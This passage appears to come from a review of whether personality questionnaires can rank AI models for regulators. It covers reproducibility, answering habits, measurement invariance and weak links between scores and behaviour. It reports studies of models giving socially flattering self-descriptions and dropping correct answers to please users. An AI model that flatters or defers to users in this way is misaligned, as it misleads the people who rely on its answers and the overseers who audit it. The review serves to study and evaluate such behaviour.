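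Larger models answered each question more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

- **Order:** Shuffling the items could change scores substantially, but only when the model could see its earlier answers. With one item per request and no history, the model has no order to react to.
- **Paraphrase:** In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the items added significantly to the variation from shuffling. In the 19 smaller ones it made no significant difference.
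- **Reasoning:** Answers varied more when models reasoned first. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then follows it to a different answer.
- **Conversation history:** Seeing earlier answers made the 19 smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent.

They also rewrote items that made little sense for an AI, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, which suggests that such items aren't the main cause of the variation.

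Whether conversation history affects scores depends on the set-up. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that when models played a character, their self-reports barely changed between the sixth and 18th turns of a conversation, by no more than 0.20 points on average. But observers' ratings of the most intense characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, so the conversation had an effect that didn't show up in the self-reports.

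### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Two papers disagree more in their conclusions than in their data. Shao and colleagues describe high reproducibility, whereas Tosato and colleagues describe persistent instability and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

| | Shao and colleagues | Tosato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine commercial services, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 open models, most with fewer than 50 billion parameters |
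| Item order | Fixed | 250 random orders |
| Earlier answers visible | No | Yes, except in the tests without history |
| Item wording | Fixed | Original and 100 paraphrases |
| Reasoning | Off | Off and on |
| Main measure | Agreement between runs | Spread of answers to each question |

Shao and colleagues held constant nearly everything that Tosato and colleagues varied. The models Shao and colleagues tested were also mostly newer, and they gave similar, socially approved answers to many items. A model that answers 5 to every item about kindness has little room to vary because its score is already at the end of the scale. Tosato and colleagues say this may partly explain why their larger models had steadier scores.

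Trait scores can vary less than individual answers because they are averages. If each answer to the nine conscientiousness items has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 0.3 / √9, or 0.1. If the answers all move up and down together, it stays at 0.3. The true figure is probably between the two, since a model with its earlier answers in context may make later ones consistent with them.

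Suppose two developers' models have true scores of 3.9 and 4.0, and the tester gives each model the items once in a random order. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model with the lower true score will score higher about a quarter of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this will happen about 40% of the time. Chance would reverse the order much less often if the true scores were half a point apart.

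A regulator could deal with some of this by averaging over many orders and wordings. Inventories take little compute to run, and with 250 random orders the error from item order would nearly vanish. But someone would still have to choose which orders, wordings and labels to include, and a different set could give a different ranking. Averaging also wouldn't settle whether to test with reasoning on or off. Tosato and colleagues' broader conclusion about unsafe behaviour goes further than their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers.

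### Recognising a model by its answers

Shao and colleagues also trained standard classification programs to identify a model from its answers. They trained each program on four of the five runs and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every run had served as the test. At best, the programs identified about 84% of the 90 runs correctly, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Programs trained on the English answers identified up to 78% of the Chinese runs, and those trained on the Chinese answers identified up to 73% of the English runs.

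This shows that the answers contain something stable about each model, but it doesn't show that they measure a trait. The programs worked from the answers to individual items instead of trait scores, so they could identify a model from a few odd habits. In Shao and colleagues' results, the programs still reached accuracies of 0.67 to 0.78 using only the pattern of which items a model left unanswered, which contains no trait score.

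A model's general answering habits could also make it recognisable. Plisiecki and colleagues found that one common dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. This dimension was partly related to how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly to how socially desirable its answers are. Two models with different answering habits could get different scores for empathy, mindfulness and personality without differing in any of those traits.

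Recognizing models may still help an auditor check whether a developer has quietly replaced one. At 84% accuracy, though, about one run in six would be identified as the wrong model, so a single mismatch would be weak evidence of a replacement.

### When another team runs the test

Direct evidence from a second team is scarce. The closest example so far is the Inspect Evals check of TRAIT, in which the profiles matched well but the top model changed on three of eight traits. Earlier studies of similar models reached opposite conclusions. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024), a review, describes one team that found GPT-3.5 consistent on the BFI across 2,500 settings. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that those settings varied the instructions, items, language, option labels and order. The 2024 review also describes a team that found ChatGPT and Llama 2 inconsistent when equivalent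 prompts presented the options differently.

Published descriptions can also leave a second team unsure how to repeat a study. The abstract of Tosato and colleagues' paper refers to 25 models of up to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models of up to 671 billion, including two Claude models. Shao and colleagues have published their prompts, code and raw results, far more than most teams provide. But they left the temperature at each service's default, which a developer can change without the second team knowing.

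The model itself may have changed too. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its trait profiles depend on the test conditions and may not carry over to later versions. A second team can download the same file of an open model and test it years later, but if only the developer hosts the model, the team can repeat the test only while the developer keeps that version available.

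## Whether the same score means the same thing in two models

Even if every team that tested a model got the same score, that score might not be comparable with another model's. A model can score 3.6 on extraversion because it has a lot of the trait, because it interprets the items in its own way, or because it tends to pick high numbers. The third premise holds only if differences in score come from differences in the trait, and repeating the test can't show whether they do.

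### The item model and a reversed ranking

A simple equation describes how a trait produces the answer to one item:

X = a + b·T + e

Here X is the answer and T is the respondent's level of the trait. The item's baseline, a, shifts the answer by the same amount at every trait level. The item's link to the trait, b, is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one point, and e is random noise.

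For measurement invariance, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a general definition that the psychometrician William Meredith proposed in 1993:

F(X | T, g) = F(X | T)

F is the distribution of the answers and g is the group. Once someone's trait level is known, their group adds no information about how they will answer. Two equally extraverted people should be equally likely to agree with "is talkative", even if one lives in Leeds and the other in Lyon.

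When two models differ in a and b, their scores can put them in the wrong order.

| | Baseline a | Link b | Trait level T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 + 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 + 0.7 × 3.0 = 3.6 |

Model B has less of the trait but scores higher. The example contains no noise, so more runs would give the same wrong ranking. A regulator would see only the two scores, 3.5 and 3.6, and couldn't work out three unknowns from one number per model.

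Changes within one model are easier to interpret. If model B's trait level rose from 3.0 to 3.4, its score would rise from 3.6 to 3.88. The score would understate the change but move in the right direction, as long as the baseline and the link had stayed the same.

### How an answering habit passes for a trait

Baseline scores can differ because models have different answering habits. On the BFI-44 extraversion scale, which has eight items, three of them reverse-keyed, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 26 / 8 = 3.25 and looks slightly extraverted, while a model that answers 2 to every item scores 2.75 and looks slightly introverted. Both would score 3.0 on a scale with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

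Most habits are weaker than this, and reverse-keyed items make it possible to measure them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, add a term for habit to the item model. Call it h, and let F be a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones before flipping. On a five-point scale, the trait pushes F and R in opposite directions and the habit pushes them in the same direction, so a tester can separate the two:

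T = 3 + (F − R) / 2

h = (F + R) / 2 − 3

If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the ordinary trait score equals T + h × (1 − 2p). The habit cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed. A habit of picking high numbers raises the score when fewer than half are reverse-keyed and lowers the score when more than half are.

Suppose that on a five-point scale, before reverse-scoring, model P averages 4.4 on forward-keyed items and 3.0 on reverse-keyed ones, while model Q averages 3.8 and 2.2. Model P then has a trait level of 3.7 and a tendency to agree, regardless of content, that adds 0.7 to its raw answers. Model Q has a trait level of 3.8 and no such tendency. P scores higher if all the items are forward-keyed, but Q scores higher if the inventory has equal numbers of each kind.

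| Items in the scale | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| All forward-keyed | **4.40** | 3.80 |
| Five forward-keyed, three reverse-keyed | **3.88** | 3.80 |
| Equal numbers of each | 3.70 | **3.80** |
| Two forward-keyed, eight reverse-keyed | 3.28 | **3.80** |

A developer that helps choose the inventory could pick one that suits its model's habit, even if every item comes from a respected questionnaire.

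### The study of 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models and Grok 4.2. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation, and the researchers compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people.

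They looked at how F and R correlate across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool", and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in habit, those who pick high numbers for one statement will also pick high numbers for the other, and the correlation will be positive.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
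|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

On every trait, the correlation is negative for people and positive for models. The share of the variation that comes from habit is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, and without them the models' share is still about 78% to 87%.

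Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, so a regulator couldn't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each. A model's tendency was also fairly stable across similar questionnaires. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues' programs could recognise a model from its answers, since a stable tendency identifies a model whether or not it has a stable trait.

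The 81% to 90% figure describes how models differ in their raw answers, not in their scores. Scoring a balanced inventory removes most of the habit. In the IPIP-NEO, 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so a habit of 0.5 moves the neuroticism score by only 0.05. But little variation remains once the habit is removed, because most of the 56 models had trait levels close to the midpoint. On a scale with few reverse-keyed items, almost all of the habit stays in the published score.

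The results are also less bad for the proprietary models, which a regulator would care about most. Their habits were about as strong as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as strong on openness and extraversion. Their correlations were weaker than the open models' but still positive, so even these models differed more in habit than in trait. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Among the open models, the habit shrank only slightly as the number of parameters grew.

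#### What the habit does to alpha

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking. Across all 29 measures, including the five personality scales, the models' answers were less consistent when a larger share of the items was reverse-keyed, with a correlation of −0.95 (compared with −0.41 in people). Where all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, answers were barely consistent across items, and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

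The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions and also appeared in behavioural tasks. For example, in a choice between two lotteries, a model that tends to pick option B will look risk-seeking if the risky lottery is always option B.

Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine published alphas with this problem in mind, including those in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. The problem probably affects that study less than most. Its main inventory, the IPIP-NEO, is nearly balanced, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered alpha. Its variation also came from one model playing many characters, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared many models that were not assigned characters.

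One possible remedy is to reverse the answer options on half the items, which would balance a scale without rewording any items. Meyer and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Reversing the options on every item didn't work.

### Whether models' answers form five traits

A balanced inventory deals with answering habits, but the links between items and traits may also differ between models. The usual check is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the items of a Big Five inventory form roughly five groups. If a model's answers group differently, averaging them under the five human traits may produce scores that don't describe anything about the model.

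Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ran this check on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023; a version appeared at an ACM conference in 2025). They first gave each model the 50-item IPIP form and compared its answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the forward-keyed ones. In people, the difference averaged close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

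They then had each model complete the BFI-2 as 100 different characters. The same statistical procedure that produces five clean blocks in human data, one per trait, produced none for any of the three models, though GPT-4 partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones. Without characters, the answers varied too little to analyse unless the researchers fixed the first answer in advance, and even then they formed no clean blocks.

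Sühr and colleagues also tested how well a strict five-trait model fits the answers. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, should be at least 0.95.

| Respondents | Fit with earlier answers visible | Fit with each item on its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| People (on the 50-item IPIP form) | 0.71 | |

Human data also fail the test, and the gap between GPT-4's figure and the human figure is smaller than the gap between the human figure and the cut-off. Replication Index's *the misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019), a blog post in defence of the Big Five, attributes the poor fit to the strict model, which assumes that each item is linked to only one trait. Most items are also weakly linked to other traits. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence that a trait doesn't exist, in people or in models. The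 missing blocks are better evidence, because in that case the procedure that failed for the models worked for people.

Neither result compares one model with another. Sühr and colleagues would have needed an acceptable fit within each model before testing whether a and b matched between models, but no model had one. Their three models are also from 2023.

#### Zierahn and colleagues on 244 models

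Zierahn and colleagues (July 2026) first judged whether the items of five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model. The original items did not meet an acceptable standard, but versions adapted for models could. The team then gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families, treating each model as one respondent, as in a comparison between developers.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, so a regulator that published five scores per model from such data would be publishing only about two distinct measurements. A general tendency to give flattering answers could produce this result, as could a tendency to agree if the questionnaire is unbalanced. Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction tuning moved base models'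 scores in the socially desirable direction. They conclude that human personality frameworks are misleading when used to compare and govern models.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, write that a model's identity explains substantial variation in their data. Both findings can be true, because the percentage of variance that models explain depends on how much scores vary for other reasons. Suppose scores have an overall standard deviation of one point. Models would account for 3% of the variance if their averages had a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. If repeated runs of the same model differed by only 0.05 points, many of the models would still be easy to tell apart.

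If only reworded items suit language models, a regulator would have to write an official version and keep its wording fixed. It couldn't then compare the results directly with human averages or with earlier studies that used the original wording.

### A narrow and flattering range

Well-known chatbots tend to describe themselves as kind, hard-working and calm. Pellert and colleagues called the Big Five profiles of their six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports that models persistently tend to give socially approved answers on a 100-item questionnaire.

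*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives BFI scores for three generations of OpenAI models, each tested 20 times. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across runs for the models and across individuals for people.

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
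| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

The models' agreeableness scores lie within 0.03 points of one another. Changing one answer by one point on the BFI-44's nine-item agreeableness scale moves the score by 0.11, more than three times as much. If a tester ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o once each, GPT-3.5 Turbo would score as more agreeable about 47% of the time. The tester would need more than 500 runs of each model before the gap was twice its standard error, and even then the gap would be too small to matter.

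GPT-5's conscientiousness score is 0.57 points above GPT-4o's, far more than chance would produce over 20 runs. The repeated runs show only that the scores differ. GPT-5 might be more conscientious, or its training might have taught it to describe itself more favourably.

Models get flattering personality ratings from people as well as from themselves. According to the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova, researchers at the University of Mainz gave Big Five tests to seven models, which rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than a human comparison group did. The researchers then had people and chatbots write texts and rate each other's. People rated the chatbots more favourably than themselves on all five traits, most of all on emotional stability. The high scores may therefore reflect something real about how chatbots write, but they don't help to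 rank developers if nearly every developer's model gets them.

Balanced keying can't remove social desirability bias. A model that always picks the flattering answer agrees that it is considerate and disagrees that it is rude, as an agreeable respondent would. Meyer and colleagues' analysis therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait rather than as a response habit. Two developers could publish different agreeableness scores from a perfectly balanced inventory just because one had trained its model harder to make a good impression.

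Heston and Gillette (2025), in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, gave a Big Five test and a Jungian type test to one model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all publicly available in April 2024. They found clear differences between the models. But different answering habits would also produce distinct profiles, so the finding doesn't settle the third premise.

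### Why models may differ from one another

Much of this evidence compares models with people. A defender of the proposal could reply that a regulator only needs to compare models with each other, and that models resemble each other much more than they resemble people. The inventory might therefore measure the same thing in every model, even if that thing is unlike human personality.

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that nobody can assume the same score means the same thing in two models. Their example is MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model further on legal questions, its overall score rises, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general. The score relates to general ability differently in that model than in one without the extra training. Since developers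 fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data, a score on a shared test may not mean the same thing across them.

The same argument applies to personality items. Suppose one developer trains its model to deny having feelings, and a competitor doesn't. The first model will reject "worries a lot" and "gets nervous easily" and score low on neuroticism, even if it's just as likely as the competitor's model to write an anxious reply. In the item model, this training has lowered the baseline for those items.

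This argument rests on plausibility, and the paper's numerical example gives it only limited support. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 100 times and examined the item about being inventive. The item's standardised link to openness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. But runs of GPT-4 differ only through random sampling, not in personality as people do, and there's little reason to expect random variation to follow the Big Five. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

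Invariance between any two models is hard to test because psychologists estimate a and b from hundreds of respondents in each group, but a model that answers as itself is a single respondent. If the tester creates variation by assigning characters, the analysis describes how each model plays characters. If the tester pools many models into groups, such as all Llama models and all GPT models, the analysis may describe the groups without showing whether two particular models are comparable.

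### How much invariance a comparison needs

Defenders of the inventories reasonably point out that strict invariance often fails between groups of people too, for instance when they answer in different languages, and psychologists still use the questionnaires. There are also weaker forms of invariance: metric invariance requires only the links, b, to match, and scalar invariance requires the baselines, a, to match as well. Strict invariance also requires equal noise, which is often unnecessary for comparing averages.

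That requirement is easier to meet, but AI models probably still don't meet it. Ranking developers by their average scores still requires matching baselines, and answering habits and training disturb those baselines. Psychologists who find a mismatch between human groups can identify the items responsible and drop them or adjust for them, but a regulator with one respondent per model can't easily do the same.

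Serapio-García and colleagues argue instead that researchers who average the items don't need to check the factor structure, provided that the scores are reliable and relate to other measures as they should. Their exploratory analysis of 13 models still found more of the expected structure in the larger, instruction-tuned ones. Their argument seems reasonable for work on characters within one model. But their validity evidence consists of correlations, which can't show whether a model's scores are all too high or too low. GPT-4o could pass all of their checks even if every score were half a point too high.

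Some uses need only a ranking, and according to the position paper, machine-learning benchmarks often rank models in a stable order even when the exact scores mean little. In one well-known example, researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, and the scores changed but the order of the models held. But this stability depends on the models having the same training data, and competing developers don't share theirs. The ranking of models A and B above was also wrong even though there was no measurement error. When models have different baselines, a ranking is reliable only if those differences are small compared with the gaps between models.

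Another response is to write new items for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, derived traits from how 25 models answered 300 new items, instead of assuming the five traits used to describe humans. Researchers would still need to check that baselines are equal across models.

### Comparisons that survive

An auditor can validly check a developer's reported score because the model, items and protocol are the same both times, so a and b are the same too. The auditor needs only a repeatable test. Comparing one hosted model's answers on two dates can still show that something has changed, though the scores alone won't identify the change.

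Comparing successive releases is riskier, because new training can change how a model answers as well as what it tends to do. Scoring forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately helps distinguish the two. Suppose the old release averages 3.8 on forward-keyed items and 2.2 on reverse-keyed ones before flipping, and the new one averages 4.2 and 2.6. On an extraversion scale with three reverse-keyed items out of eight, the score rises from 3.8 to 3.9, but the whole increase comes from a greater tendency to pick higher numbers. If the forward-keyed average had risen while the reverse-keyed one fell, the cause would more likely be a change in the trait or in how favourably the model describes itself.

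Only large score gaps between models from different developers deserve much attention. If, for example, each model's baseline could be off by up to half a point in either direction, two models would need to differ by more than a full point before their order was certain. A regulator would need evidence for whatever margin it used. The gap should also appear on a balanced scale, on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, and among items that both models answered, since models leave different items blank. Both models should take the test in the same language. Shao and colleagues advise against assuming that a translated questionnaire measures the same thing as the original.

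A regulator can avoid the problem by reporting answers without interpreting them as traits. For example, the statement "Model A agreed with this item in all five runs, and model B in one" can be true whatever the item measures. Shao and colleagues similarly present their results as response profiles, and call the profiles' validity as measures of any trait provisional.

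## Whether the scores predict how models behave

The fourth premise is that a model's score helps predict how it behaves, such as whether it gives in to a user who disagrees with it. Researchers have tested this premise in two ways that are easy to confuse, and most published results come from the one that doesn't compare models from different developers.

### Prediction within one model and between models

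A within-model test varies one model's settings, such as its prompt or temperature, and checks whether its behaviour shifts with its score. A between-model test checks whether models with higher average scores behave differently from models with lower ones. To compare models across developers, the scores need to predict these differences between models.

The two can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, sycophancy means how often a model drops its answer when a user disagrees.

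| | Agreeableness in three settings | Sycophancy in the same settings | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 30%, 35%, 40% | 4.0 and 35% |
| Model B | 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 | 10%, 15%, 20% | 4.5 and 15% |

Within each model, sycophancy rises with agreeableness. But model B scores higher on agreeableness than model A on average and is less sycophantic. A regulator who knew only the within-model result would warn people about model B instead of model A.

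Kocielnik and colleagues separate the two effects with a regression:

y = β₀ + β_within × (x − x̄) + β_between × x̄ + e

Here y is the model's behaviour in one run, x is its score in that run, x̄ is its average score over all runs and e is noise. In the example, β_within is +25 percentage points of sycophancy per point of agreeableness, and β_between is −40.

### Trait scores and five measures of behaviour

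Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran a large within-model test (this is a separate study from the one on contamination). They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk:** The model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
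- **Implicit bias:** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and later rates its confidence in the same answers again. This gives two measures, overconfidence and inconsistency.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer.

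For most pairs of trait and behaviour, research on people gave Han and colleagues an expected direction. Agreeable people, for example, tend to take fewer risks and to be more sycophantic. (A high agreeableness score is therefore not plainly good news, even in a person.)

About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance, so the scores had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the predicted direction, close to the 50% that chance would produce, so a regulator could not have used a high score to predict which way a model would lean.

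Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links between scores and behaviour, statistically significant or not, 68% ran in the expected direction for GPT-4o, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. It is the study's most encouraging result for using inventories, since it suggests that more capable models might behave more like their self-descriptions. But when Kocielnik and colleagues later tested the same Qwen model with a different measure of success, its Big Five scores were nearly unrelated to its behaviour.

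The headline figures appear to be within-model results, because the percentages for most traits are consistent with 60 tests each (12 models times five measures). For openness, 31.7% of links were significant, which matches 19 out of 60.

Han and colleagues also pooled runs across models. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models but with more among the six large ones, and both links were significant. The researchers describe adjusting for temperature and prompt but not for the model, so these results mix differences within models with differences between them. The results are still a reason not to assume that a trait score predicts the same behavior in every developer's models.

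#### What varied between runs

In these tests, only small changes to the setup could make a model's score vary. The researchers used three temperatures and three system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation): an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They ran each combination three times, for 27 runs per model.

This is a strange way to look for the effects of personality. Psychologists who want to know whether anxious people avoid risk compare anxious people with calm ones, rather than testing one person 27 times with slightly different instructions. The expected direction of each effect comes from differences between people, so failing to find it within a model doesn't show that it is absent between models.

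Han and colleagues created larger differences by telling the models to be agreeable. They then used regression to test how well a score or a behaviour predicted whether a model had received this instruction. A coefficient of 0 means that the measure does not help predict this. The coefficient for the agreeableness score was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, so the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.03.

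The contrast is stark, but it was less clear across the three prompt styles tested. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant at the top of that range. A second instruction, to show self-control, raised self-regulation scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. The instructions therefore affected what the models wrote about themselves far more than they affected the models' choices, though the first may have had some effect on sycophancy.

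### Asking about a specific behaviour

In people, broad traits only weakly predict what someone will do in a particular task, so the problem might be the Big Five rather than questionnaires in general. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in June 2026, using the same four tasks and two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

One questionnaire was the BFI-44. The other covered one behaviour at a time, following the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that what people intend to do in a situation best predicts what they will do. The BFI might measure whether a respondent is cautious in general, while this questionnaire measures whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. Each task had two versions of the questions, one for each of two policies, such as playing safe or seeking gains.

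The main tests were again within-model. With two relevant traits for each task, the Big Five gave 88 combinations of model, task and trait. Only three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about four. The best average correlation for any trait on the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks was 0.07.

Part of the reason is that the scores contained little real variation. Two openness scores from the same model under the same settings, taken in separate conversations, correlated at only 0.01, so the variation was almost entirely noise and couldn't predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also had each model play 30 different characters. The openness correlation then rose to 0.61, but the Big Five still failed to predict behaviour within models. This second failure is better evidence against the inventory than the first, because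 the scores had become much more repeatable.

The questions about specific behaviour were much better predictors when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The average correlation was 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias. The researchers then moved the task to a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

| Task | What the questions measured | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
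|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The realistic test is to give the questionnaire and measure the behavior in separate conversations, because when a member of the public asks the model for advice, the chat won't contain a regulator's questionnaire.

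#### How the questionnaire changed the behaviour

The link between scores and sycophancy disappeared because the questionnaire had been influencing the models. They almost never gave in to the user after questions about independent judgement, but they gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation.

The Big Five Inventory had a similar effect, even though none of its items concern disagreement. After completing it, the models gave in 17% of the time and turned over about 13 cards instead of nine. An auditor who ran the inventory and then tested behaviour in the same conversation could make a sycophantic model look independent. Testing behaviour in a new conversation avoids this problem.

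#### The links that survived

The honesty link held across separate conversations, but mainly because of a few models. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.15 or below for seven of the other eight models. Hardly any model in the study was close to the average of 0.53, so an auditor would have to check each one before trusting its answers.

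The link for implicit bias also survived, but in the opposite direction. When a model reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its answers were more stereotyped, so taking the stated intention at face value would have led to the wrong conclusion. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suspect that safety training changed the models' self-reports more than their underlying associations.

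The two policies also make the same-conversation correlations harder to interpret. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the results fell into two clusters, one for each version of the questions, so much of the correlation reflects the difference between the versions. It doesn't show that, within one version, a model with a slightly higher score would behave slightly differently.

### Evidence from comparing models

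Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the between-model test, using each of the 11 models' average score and average behaviour. The results look quite different from the near-zero correlations within models. Here a positive slope means score and behaviour were related in the direction expected from people.

| Expected link | Standardised slope between models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| More neurotic, takes less risk | 0.63 | 0.003 |
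| More conscientious, more honest | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| More open, more honest | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| More open, less biased | −0.96 | 0.01 |

The first row is the best evidence in any of these studies that a regulator could use the scores to compare models. Models with higher self-reported anxiety scores turned over fewer cards on average. Kocielnik and colleagues write that self-reports could therefore be useful for choosing between models, even though they don't track how one model's behaviour changes.

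This evidence is thin, though, because these are the largest of eight slopes, the researchers call the test underpowered, and with only 11 models, one unusual model can create or hide a pattern. The expected direction is also open to question, because in the 2025 study many of the same researchers had listed the effect of neuroticism on risk-taking in people as unclear.

The link in the last row is just as large but runs in the wrong direction, since models that scored as more open were more biased. The paper gives a p-value of 0.01 for this link in one place and describes it as non-significant in another. A regulator who used openness as a sign of low bias would have ranked the models in roughly reverse order.

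Questions about specific behaviour predicted behaviour better within models than between them, so they didn't solve the problem of comparing models. Between models, the slope for intentions was a significant 0.24 in the card game and −0.03 for implicit bias.

#### Sexism, racism and moral values

Jung and colleagues tested the validity of questionnaire scores by ranking 16 models by score and again by behaviour in a realistic task, then measuring how well the two rankings agreed. (A 17th model, trained on data from psychology experiments, couldn't follow the task instructions.) None of their three questionnaires measures the Big Five, but a regulator would need the same kind of test.

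| Questionnaire | Realistic task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | Whether white users get better-off areas |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Which moral values the advice supports |

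The models' rankings by questionnaire score and by behavior agreed weakly at best. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and community in its letters for women. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their housing advice.

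The questionnaires did agree with one another. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, much as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. An auditor who checked these questionnaires only against other questionnaires would have judged them valid.

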